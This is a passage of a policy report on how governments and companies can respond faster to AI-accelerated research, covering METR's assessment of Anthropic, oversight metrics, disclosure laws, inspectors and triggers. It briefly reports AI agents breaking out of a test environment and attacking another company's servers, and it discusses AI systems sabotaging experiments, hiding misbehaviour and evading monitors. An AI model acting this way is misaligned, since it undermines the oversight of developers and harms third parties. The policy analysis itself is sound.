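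The steps can overlap. A company can start making doses while trials are still running, but it may have to throw them away if the vaccine fails. A purchase commitment that covers failed doses would make that risk acceptable. Faster design also matters more than the table suggests if the pathogen keeps changing, because developers must update the vaccine repeatedly. *The Defender's Advantage* argues that a 100-day vaccine could be decisive against a stable virus but would be much weaker against one that behaves like influenza.

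If the government had planned the distribution, respirators from a full stockpile could reach people in about two weeks, nearly eight months before the vaccine in the fastest scenario. Air-cleaning equipment would already be running. These older, simpler technologies would have to limit the damage until the vaccine arrived, and AI can do little to provide them after an outbreak has begun.

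## Getting information out of AI companies

Every defence described so far works better with early warning. Only the frontier companies can give the first warning about their own models, because outsiders cannot test a new model or watch what it does during internal deployment.

### What public models leave out

When METR reported on Anthropic in November 2026, the company had at least three recent models that the public had never seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says they were codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 and finished training between July and October.

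Including unreleased models changes the estimate of how fast AI is improving. Anthropic's technical documentation for Haiku 5.5, one of its released models, put the company's progress at 1.7 times the earlier pace. METR's estimate was higher, at 1.9 times, because it included unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably conclude that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate had not changed. This may partly explain why Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent speed-up as of August.

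IFP worries that the gap between internal and public models could become a source of power, for example if a company's private models were much better at hacking or persuasion than anything its customers or government could use. It argues that policymakers need more information than open letters and the companies' private studies provide.

### What companies could measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics. Some track how much of the research AI does and how fast models improve. Others track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. The gap can widen even if people do as much checking as before. For example, if staff can check 100 experiments a week and AI agents increase the number run each week from 100 to 300, two-thirds go unchecked.

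A company can make almost any of these metrics look better without changing its research, as six of them show:

| Metric | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Which tasks AI could take over | The company publishes only strong results, or the test problems leak into the training data |
| Use of computing power | Whether AI agents inside the company are using a growing share of its chips | The company counts its research agents as product testing |
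| Researchers' time | Whether staff still check the work of AI systems | An hour spent approving code unread counts as an hour of review |
| Defects in AI-generated work | Whether errors are getting past reviewers | A company that checks less carefully finds fewer defects |
| Subversion incidents | How often AI systems sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour | A narrow definition or weak monitoring keeps the number low |
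| Permission lists | What AI systems may do without human approval | The rules require approval, but the person responsible approves everything |

Even an accurate figure can be hard to interpret. One of the 14 metrics, the capital share, is computing costs as a percentage of all research spending, and it should rise as AI replaces researchers. Suppose a company spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on staff, a capital share of 80%. If competition for talent then doubles salaries, the share falls to 67%, even though people are doing no more of the research than before. The code figures are also hard to interpret, because they depend on which code is counted. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code, but The Decoder reports that the company's leaders put the share above 90% if they include scripts and experimental code.

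Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore recommend using the metrics together. For example, a company could instruct an AI system to sabotage test experiments and record how often its monitors notice. If they catch 40% of the planted attempts, the company could estimate that 20 detected incidents in real research mean about 50 took place. This estimate is rough, because a system told to cheat may behave differently from one that cheats unprompted. It would still be more informative than the number of detected incidents alone, which a company could reduce by switching off its monitors.

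Comparing how much AI speeds up different research teams would also help. If AI doubled the output of researchers who make models more capable but raised safety researchers' output by only a quarter, safety would fall behind even though both groups were working faster. The paper considers this one of the easier things for companies to track, since they could start with staff surveys and tests they already run.

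Some of this information is commercially sensitive. The paper recommends that governments collect four metrics in confidence: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the use of computing power and the capital share. It suggests they might publish only industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide one reckless company among several careful ones, so governments would need each company's figures.

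### METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on far more internal information than outsiders normally get. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff studied data on the training of Anthropic's models, the computing power used for them and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. They also saw the company's analyses and forecasts and interviewed its employees.

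The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's overall judgement was less precise. Most of the team thought that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. A rule that takes lawmakers two years to adopt would arrive after 31 months' worth of progress at the old pace if the figure is 1.3, and after 72 months' worth if it is 3.

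It was harder to determine how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not caused it. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. If the contributions simply add up, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without it. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

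This attribution is weaker than the benchmark result, because Anthropic didn't also do the same research without AI for comparison. Even with training compute ruled out, the company may have paid for more experiments, or for more AI agents to run them. Some of that spending would count as part of AI's contribution, since agents can't do research without chips, but spending on experiments designed by people would not.

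### Why the staff surveys count for little

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls. Those who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, The Indian Express reports. A few months earlier, users of Mythos 5 had estimated about half that. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

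The two results can both be true. If AI did 55% of the work 12 times as fast and the other 45% took as long as before, the work overall would go only about twice as fast. That 45% might include waiting for experiments to finish or deciding which results to trust.

METR had also encountered unreliable answers. In a METR (2026) experiment with open-source programmers, some participants reported very large speed-ups, but the measurements could not establish whether AI had made the newly recruited participants faster or slower. The experiment was also limited because the programmers and tasks that gained most from AI may have stayed out of it. METR (2026) criticized the small staff survey behind Anthropic's February risk report, and warned in May that the company had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI could do all of it.

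Code output does not settle the question either. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what an eightfold increase in merged code implied for research. In all his models, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. But he assumed that each line was as useful as a line written before 2025, some of his colleagues disagreed, and only Claude had checked his mathematics.

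### What METR could not establish

Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. METR found no major shortage of ideas, data or computing power that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this finding, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more data.

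Anthropic's records should contain some of the best evidence on whether limited computing power for experiments would prevent an intelligence explosion. But thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so economists who study the feedback loop cannot use it.

The headline figure could be too high or too low. It may be too high because the index favours tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, while much valuable work is messier. Anthropic's progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look fast. On the other hand, some growth rates had recently risen again, and the index has at times understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

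The study covered only one company, and OpenAI or Google might have automated more of their research or gained less from automating it. METR had earlier tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report*, but it was assessing whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside a company. It did not produce comparable figures for the speed of research at all four.

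### Whose version does the public get?

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what kinds of important evidence were missing. Anthropic had also turned down a few of METR's requests for data. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than it should on a question this important.

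Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, he argued that explaining exactly what had sped up the research would show other developers how to do the same, increasing the risks that worried METR. He also said that the details were commercially sensitive. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Both reasons are plausible, and outsiders cannot tell which reason applies to which redaction.

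One way around this would be to give the full report to a government body that does not compete with the companies, such as CAISI. Officials could then check, without publishing the roadmap, whether the hidden evidence supported METR's conclusions. McCandlish promised a separate Anthropic report within weeks on how fast the company is progressing and where it stands under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks. That report would be useful but would not be an independent check.

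In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR saw, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

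The public statement was therefore arithmetically defensible, but it gave readers little idea of how close the company was to the threshold. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After reading the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and said that Anthropic appeared to have passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic writes these thresholds, measures how far it is from them and decides how to describe the result, so without METR's access nobody outside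 the company would have known that there was anything to dispute.

### Voluntary disclosure and mandatory reports

Most of what the public knows about automated research comes from companies that chose to publish it, and publishing exposes them to criticism. After METR's report came out, commentators accused Anthropic of hastening what it warned about, while companies that had not invited evaluators avoided this criticism. If disclosure mainly brings criticism, fewer companies will volunteer information, and those with the most worrying figures have the strongest reason to withhold them. A legal duty to disclose would remove this disadvantage by applying to all companies.

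California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly covers AI companies' internal use of their models. Large frontier companies must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These are due every three months unless the company proposes another reasonable schedule. If AI progress doubled in speed, a three-month interval would cover as much change as six months did before.

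The law's main omission is that it doesn't require companies to report changes in their research itself, such as a doubling of its speed or the use of AI agents to choose experiments. Companies have to report only the risks they have assessed as catastrophic, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

The rules on incidents also leave gaps. Companies generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. If nobody gets hurt, a model evading its developer's controls counts only under narrower conditions, including that it used deception and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an AI system broke out of its test environment and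 attacked another company's servers, as OpenAI's agents did in July, lawyers could disagree about whether the law required a report.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates a dedicated office in the state's financial regulator. Faster reports are more useful while an incident is still going on. But even a strict incident law yields little information about a gradual loss of oversight in which nothing has visibly gone wrong yet.

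IFP wants Congress to fill part of this gap with a federal law requiring companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and specify how their models should behave. It also asks companies to publish information on automation trends before such a law passes. The first reports would be more useful if Congress or CAISI defined the metrics in advance, because otherwise each company could count AI-written code or AI-led research in its own way.

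### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal what a company has left out of its reports. SB 53 forbids companies from punishing certain employees who warn the authorities that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. It also requires large companies to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. However, these protections cover only people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so they may not cover an engineer who trains models and notices that nobody reviews the agents' work.

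Whistleblowing is also a poor way to follow a trend, because one person may know about a concealed incident but not how the whole company divides its computing power. Automation could weaken whistleblowing further. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that if companies need far fewer researchers, a handful of people could make the decisions with few internal checks. There would then be fewer employees who might object, and the company could more easily guess who had talked.

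### Auditors and resident inspectors

An auditor can check a company's figures against its records, which readers of a published report cannot do. KSL notes that the Trump administration has preferred to encourage companies to police themselves. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored its auditor would face embarrassment but no legal penalty. The accord could help with companies' internal use of AI if auditors examined the research process as well as finished products.

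Even a good audit goes out of date as a company trains new models. Anthropic finished training three models in about four months, so a yearly audit would miss most of them. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a company with continuing access to its staff and data, so they could follow each new model as the company began to use it. Anthropic has promised to accept such evaluators. McCandlish says this commitment is separate from METR's study, which ended on a fixed date.

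Nuclear power offers a working precedent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant site. They can enter the plant without notice, attend its meetings and examine its records, and the commission publishes regular inspection reports. It moves inspectors to another site after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. Resident inspectors can still miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid over a period of years, while resident inspectors were on site.

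Bank supervision resembles AI oversight in that the most important evidence is confidential. Examiners at the largest American banks see internal records year-round, and their regulators keep most of the findings secret. This shows that a government can inspect a company closely without handing its secrets to competitors. But access is not enough. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had not understood how vulnerable the bank was, and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they did find.

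Embedded evaluators at an AI company would start from a weaker position than nuclear inspectors or bank examiners, who work for regulators with legal powers. An invited evaluator needs the company's goodwill to stay. METR takes no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, but it receives model access and free usage from the companies it studies. Evaluators would also struggle to keep up with tens of thousands of agents running at once, so they would need their own AI tools and a way to check that the company's logs were complete.

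The terms of access therefore matter as much as the access itself. METR's agreement let it disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether they affected its conclusions. That is the only reason the public knows how much is missing. An evaluator with a legal right of access could also refuse to sign off on a misleading summary like the one in August, and send the unredacted evidence to a regulator. The regulator would need staff who could understand the evidence and the authority to act on it.

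## Making government institutions respond faster

A regulator with good evidence about a company's automated research can still act too late, because it has to notice a change, understand it, decide on a response, obtain the legal authority for it and carry it out. A remedy that shortens one of these five stages may not shorten the others, so it helps to know which stages took longest in real cases.

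### Three timetables

| Stage | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | Operation Warp Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing and understanding | 14 months, from white paper to proposal | 3 months, from the veto of an earlier bill to the new one | 3 weeks, from the virus's genetic sequence to a declared emergency |
| Deciding | 32 months | 8 months | 15 weeks |
| Gaining legal authority | 8 months | 3.5 months | Almost none: the main laws already existed |
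| Carrying out | 24 months until the first fining powers over general-purpose models | Reporting duties began at once | 7 months until the first authorised vaccine |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Parliament and the member states agreed on it in December 2023, it entered into force in August 2024, and the Commission could fine the developers of general-purpose models only from 2 August 2026. The original proposal contained no rules for such models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the proposal, and legislators had to add a new part to the law while they were still negotiating the rest.

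Most of the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems, including the article on human oversight, were also due to apply from August 2026. The technical standards that companies needed were late, so the EU moved these duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Passing the postponement took only eight months. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. This suggests that European legislators can act quickly when a fixed date forces them to.

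California was faster partly because its politicians had already debated a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. He then asked a group of experts for advice. SB 53 was introduced in January 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The whole process took 23 months from the introduction of SB 1047, even though the resulting law mostly requires companies to provide documents. Even the 12 months between SB 53's introduction and its entry into force are longer than a response window of four to eight months.

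The American government launched Operation Warp Speed, its programme for COVID-19 vaccines, on 15 May 2020 and authorised the first vaccine less than seven months later, on 11 December, nine days after Britain did. Much of the speed came from preparations made before the pandemic. A 2004 law let regulators authorise unapproved medicines in an emergency, a 2005 law protected manufacturers from lawsuits, and federal scientists had studied related coronaviruses for years. The government also paid companies to make doses while trials were still running. The programme did worst at the last stage, getting doses to people. Officials had talked of vaccinating 20 million people by the end of 2020, but only about 3 million had received a dose by then.

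Operation Warp Speed is a better guide to building defences quickly than to restraining AI companies, because it paid companies to do something they already wanted to do. A government that wants a frontier AI company to slow its research has to overrule the company, which requires firmer legal authority and may end in court.

### Officials who can understand the evidence

The first two stages depend on information and on people able to interpret it. Two federal bills would provide more information. IFP reports that the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would go further in one respect by covering internal models that had shown, unprompted, that they could materially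 speed up or automate AI research, so a report could arrive before anything went wrong.

CAISI would be the natural reader of such reports, but it is small. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in fiscal year 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. IFP's target of $84 million is more than eight times that and roughly what Britain has been spending on UK AISI. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, has recommended between $50 million and $100 million. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), Anthropic, one of the companies that CAISI would have to understand, reported revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, which works out to $84 million about every 17 hours.

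IFP's budget for CAISI comes to about $456,000 for each of 184 people, and that has to cover computing as well as salaries, so CAISI could not outbid frontier companies for many researchers. It could offer them influence, which IFP considers more important than CAISI's size. IFP wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, and to station some of its staff inside the companies so that officials learn about major research projects and internal deployments as they happen.

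Hiring experts also takes time, even when the money is available. The average federal hire took about 100 days in 2023, so a government that began recruiting when a dangerous capability appeared could use up most of a four-month window before the new employees started work. Governments therefore need to hire experts before such a capability appears.

### Who is in charge

Decisions take longer when several agencies share responsibility. IFP proposes that the Commerce Department lead on frontier AI, with CAISI as the central source of technical advice, and that future executive orders make this explicit. Other agencies would manage risks in their own fields. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would handle biological threats, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would handle cyberattacks, and the Treasury would handle risks to the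 financial system.

This division suits a slow increase in risk better than an emergency. An AI agent that escaped from a company and began attacking banks would immediately concern at least four of these agencies, and under IFP's scheme CAISI could advise them but not command them. An emergency plan would also need to name the person who decides when the agencies disagree.

The Commerce Department may also have a conflict of interest. It promotes American exports as well as controlling some of them, and its officials may hesitate to restrict one of the country's most valuable industries. The case for Commerce is that it already employs specialists in measurement, semiconductors and export controls, and a new agency would need years to assemble them.

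### AI tools inside government

Lizka Vaintrob's *The AI Adoption Gap*, published by Forethought in April 2025, argues that the US government is falling behind the private sector in its use of AI. She expects a growing gap to leave officials less able to respond to crises caused by AI, and more likely to panic and adopt badly chosen tools when one comes. She also warns that careless adoption could let others exploit government systems. She recommends that the government adopt AI steadily now, with contingency plans and some capacity outside the federal government in case adoption fails.

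The US Government Accountability Office counted 282 uses of generative AI at 11 federal agencies in 2024, up from 32 the year before, but it is less clear whether agencies act faster as a result. In a British trial with 20,000 civil servants, participants estimated that Microsoft's Copilot assistant saved them 26 minutes a day. In a separate evaluation, Britain's Department for Business and Trade watched people do particular tasks. Copilot users wrote some documents faster but analysed spreadsheet data more slowly and less well, and the evaluation found no evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive. Both studies used the models of 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how well today's systems would do. They do show why a government should time real tasks rather than rely on staff estimates, which have also misled researchers studying software development.

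AI is a more promising way to speed up government when it handles one slow, well-defined step. In 2025 the British government tried a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish public consultation. The tool sorted the responses by theme, and its results closely matched those of officials. Agencies often spend months on this kind of reading. AI could also help CAISI go through incident reports or compare a company's published framework with its logs.

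These tools mainly shorten the understanding stage, so by Amdahl's law they save little of the total time needed to pass and apply a law. If AI had made the 14 months of preparation for the EU AI Act ten times as fast, the Commission would have saved about 13 of the 77 months between its white paper and its first fining powers, or 16%. Most of the remaining time went on negotiation between governments that disagreed and on waiting periods that legislators had chosen.

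### Licensed private verifiers

A government that can't hire enough experts could license private organisations to do some of the safety checks on AI companies. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, by the policy writer Dean Ball, compares this to financial auditing. Investors trust a company's published figures because private auditors check them under rules that a public regulator oversees. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to publish safety plans but provide no routine way to verify that they follow them. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model after SB 53 took effect, people argued online about whether the company had complied.

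Ball thinks officials would write bad technical standards and prefers to let specialists develop them. He also considers audits cheap. He puts average audit fees at under 0.10% of a public company's revenue, a figure he got largely from an AI system's analysis of regulatory data. At that rate, Anthropic would pay up to about $44 million a year, more than half the funding IFP wants for CAISI.

California's SB 813, in the form its sponsors put forward in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by their models. AB 1405, another Californian bill, is more modest. It would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

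Licensing can speed up implementation, because several firms can hire and adapt at once, and a state can change the terms of a licence faster than it can pass a law. But SB 813 rewards certification with protection in court, so developers who can choose their certifier have reason to choose the most lenient one, and a victim of that leniency could lose the right to compensation. Accounting has had the same problem. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning $52 million from the company in 2000, about half of it for work other than auditing. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board to inspect auditors. AI verifiers would probably need similar inspection from the start, and having a regulator assign them to companies would remove much of the incentive to be lenient.

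A verifier also has no authority to respond to an emergency. It can report that a company has broken its own plan, but a public body has to decide what happens next.

### Deciding before the emergency

Deciding what to do and getting the legal authority to do it took the most time in both AI laws. A government can do much of that work in advance by setting triggers, which are measurable conditions that set off an agreed response. The designers of a trigger have to decide what to measure, where to set the threshold, who declares that it has been crossed and what response follows.

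The 2009 swine flu pandemic shows why the choice of trigger matters when governments arrange a response in advance. Britain and several other European countries had already signed "sleeping" contracts for vaccine that would take effect when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. It did so in June 2009, and the contracts worked as intended. However, the definition of a pandemic depended on how far a virus had spread. The vaccine was more valuable the more dangerous the virus was, and this one proved mild for most people. Deirdre Hine, who led an official review, put the cost of the British response at about £1.2 billion but judged it proportionate given what ministers knew at the time.

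Designers of an AI trigger could make a similar mistake. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's stock-market filing, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR estimated that the pace of the company's progress roughly doubled over a similar period. A trigger tied to code output would have been activated long before one tied to progress.

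In Hyperdimensional, Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI and writes in a personal capacity, raises a deeper version of this objection. He distinguishes "weak" recursion, where a technology helps people make more of it, from "strong" recursion, where it plans and builds its own successor. Railways were weakly recursive because they carried the materials for more railways, and this caused no alarm. Ball supports laws to keep people in practical control of AI development, but he sees almost no evidence of strong recursion so far and fears that rules aimed at it will catch ordinary AI-assisted research. His distinction suggests using one trigger for speed and another for AI systems taking over decisions from people. The speed trigger is needed because even weak recursion leaves less time to build defences.

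Chan and colleagues want emergency plans for several scenarios, including mass job losses, international instability and a loss of control over AI. They also suggest agreeing on procedures with data centre operators for pausing particular research workloads without shutting down a whole site. IFP wants CAISI's guidelines to specify "if-then" commitments and the level of human oversight that automated research requires. It thinks such guidelines would be useful mostly for making officials and companies plan together for the "day after" a sudden jump in capabilities, and does not expect anyone to follow the guidelines to the letter.

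A plan that exists only as CAISI-approved guidelines would let officials skip the deciding stage, but it would not give them authority to compel a company. For that, Congress would have to pass a law in advance granting specific powers that take effect only when the trigger occurs.

### Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold

The best test of such a trigger so far happened inside a company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for automated AI research that the company can meet in either of two ways. One is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

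1. Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
2. It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that continuing the trend would probably bring still more acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years of progress in one. If better software and more computing power normally make training 9 times as effective in a year, the doubled rate would make it 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to do this, because twice the input rarely produces twice the progress.

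The words "or expects" let the company act on a forecast. Benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them, so a trigger that waits for the scores will always go off late. The sequence of Anthropic's public statements in autumn 2026, which Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, pieced together, shows how fast the assessment changed:

- **26 October:** the first version of the company's stock-market prospectus warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred.
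- **2 November:** an amended version added that this had already happened in the past, and that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- **9 November:** the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 judged that this model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain.
- **10 November:** a second amendment stated that Anthropic had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

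The last two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's whole research programme. But the filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. People found out by comparing drafts of the investor filing that Anthropic had crossed its own warning threshold.

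Securities law is probably why they learned it at all. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. A company not selling shares to the public would have had no such duty.

### What crossing the threshold changed

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that until February 2026 Anthropic's policy matched each level of capability with the safeguards required to keep risk acceptable, and committed the company to pausing if it could not provide them. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company replaced this binary trigger with more flexible responses. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

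Anthropic argues in its current policy that if one developer pauses and the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Some of its commitments apply only when it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

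That reasoning may be right, but it shows how little a voluntary trigger can bind a company. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by an Anthropic insider, notes that the company could always revise its rules. Anthropic dropped the pause pledge about eight and a half months before it declared the threshold met, and it issued four further versions of the policy between February and July. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes. Because the wording changed, nobody can be sure that the November finding would have triggered a pause under the old policy.

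Crossing the threshold now commits Anthropic mainly to monitoring its own research more closely. It plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, tests of its models' tendencies, and reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. The stricter measures, such as ensuring that even the chief executive could not misuse the models, are among the recommendations for the industry.

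On 30 November, 20 days after the determination, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He recommended a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the industry. He also said the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and had used the time to move staff to security and fix over 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

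In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi had concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would not slow down alone. These steps go further, though it is unclear whether the trigger caused them. Tech Trenches notes that, before the company declared the threshold met, the October filing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The blog also objects that outsiders cannot check the delay because they never saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic decides for itself when it is ready to resume.

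Anthropic chose the threshold, collected the data, declared the result and selected the consequences. A public trigger would have to separate these roles. A regulator or independent panel could review the evidence for a fixed number of days and then declare whether the threshold had been crossed. The law could specify a first response that neither the company nor the regulator could change without public notice.

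### False alarms and misses

Suppose a false alarm costs C and failing to respond to a real acceleration costs L, and that the response would prevent the whole loss. Acting is worthwhile when the probability p of a real acceleration satisfies:

$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

If a miss would be four times as harmful as a false alarm, the government should act when the probability of a real threat is above 20%. If the response does so little harm that a miss would be 99 times worse, it should act above 1%. Sending inspectors to a company is cheap, while halting its research could cost billions and delay useful medicines, so inspections should have a lower trigger. Anthropic accepts this point in principle. Its policy states that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding consequences, may be sensible.

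Even a good test may produce mostly false alarms. If a real acceleration had a 5% chance of beginning in any quarter, and the test detected 90% of real cases but also went off in 10% of the other quarters, only about a third of its alarms would be real. That would justify a response that requires at least a 20% chance of a real acceleration, but an official who has already sent inspectors to two false alarms may ignore the third. These numbers are invented, and nobody has the track record to replace them. METR's plausible range for Anthropic ran from well under double the old pace to well over it, so even excellent access did not settle whether the company's pace had doubled.

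The harm from missing a crossed threshold is easier to overlook, because it grows with the delay. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. If Anthropic had crossed it by then, almost four months passed before the company declared it. At twice the old pace, that delay would cover nearly eight months' worth of progress.

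Taking a limited first step, such as sending inspectors after an uncertain alarm, reduces the risk of both overreacting to a false alarm and responding too late to a real one. Inspectors can collect the evidence needed to decide whether to take more drastic action, and they can withdraw if the alarm was false.

### War games

Chan and colleagues recommend war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. Officials or company staff respond to a developing scenario, making decisions with limited time and information. These exercises cost little and can reveal missing legal powers or an unclear chain of command before a real crisis.

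In 2019, shortly before COVID-19, the US government ran a similar war game called Crimson Contagion, which simulated a flu pandemic that began in China and killed 586,000 Americans. A draft report that October described confusion over which agency was in charge, too little money, and uncertainty about how to use existing powers to obtain supplies. Many of these problems reappeared a few months later because officials had not fixed them in time. A useful war game therefore needs someone responsible for fixing the problems it reveals, and a deadline for doing so.

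There is less evidence to check AI exercises against. The organisers of Intelligence Rising, a game about competing AI developers, described patterns from 43 sessions in a 2024 paper. They found that races destabilised the simulated world and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Because the organisers wrote the game's rules, their observations are better evidence of how people behave under those rules than of how fast AI will improve. Exercises are still valuable for testing a trigger. One could give officials the November evidence, with some figures removed, and measure how many days they took to agree on whether Anthropic had crossed the line.

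### What a faster government could get wrong

Speed makes mistakes more likely, and officials acting quickly will depend on the few people who understand the technology. Most of those people work for the companies or used to. If CAISI's staff sit in company offices, and the agency also pays companies for safety work, officials may come to see the industry's problems as the companies do. Rotating staff (as the nuclear regulator does), limiting how soon they can take a job with a company they regulated, and publishing the reasons for decisions would all help. These measures would also make recruitment harder, since a researcher who can't return to industry gives up a lot of money.

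Emergency powers are the obvious example of the misuse that IFP's fifth criterion is meant to prevent. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades. Congress can end such an emergency against the president's wishes only by overriding a veto. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 had a safer default, because most of its temporary powers expired after two years and the House of Commons voted every six months on whether to keep them. An AI emergency law could go further and let powers lapse after, say, 60 days unless the legislature voted to extend them. This would limit abuse, but a hostile or deadlocked legislature could end a justified response too early.

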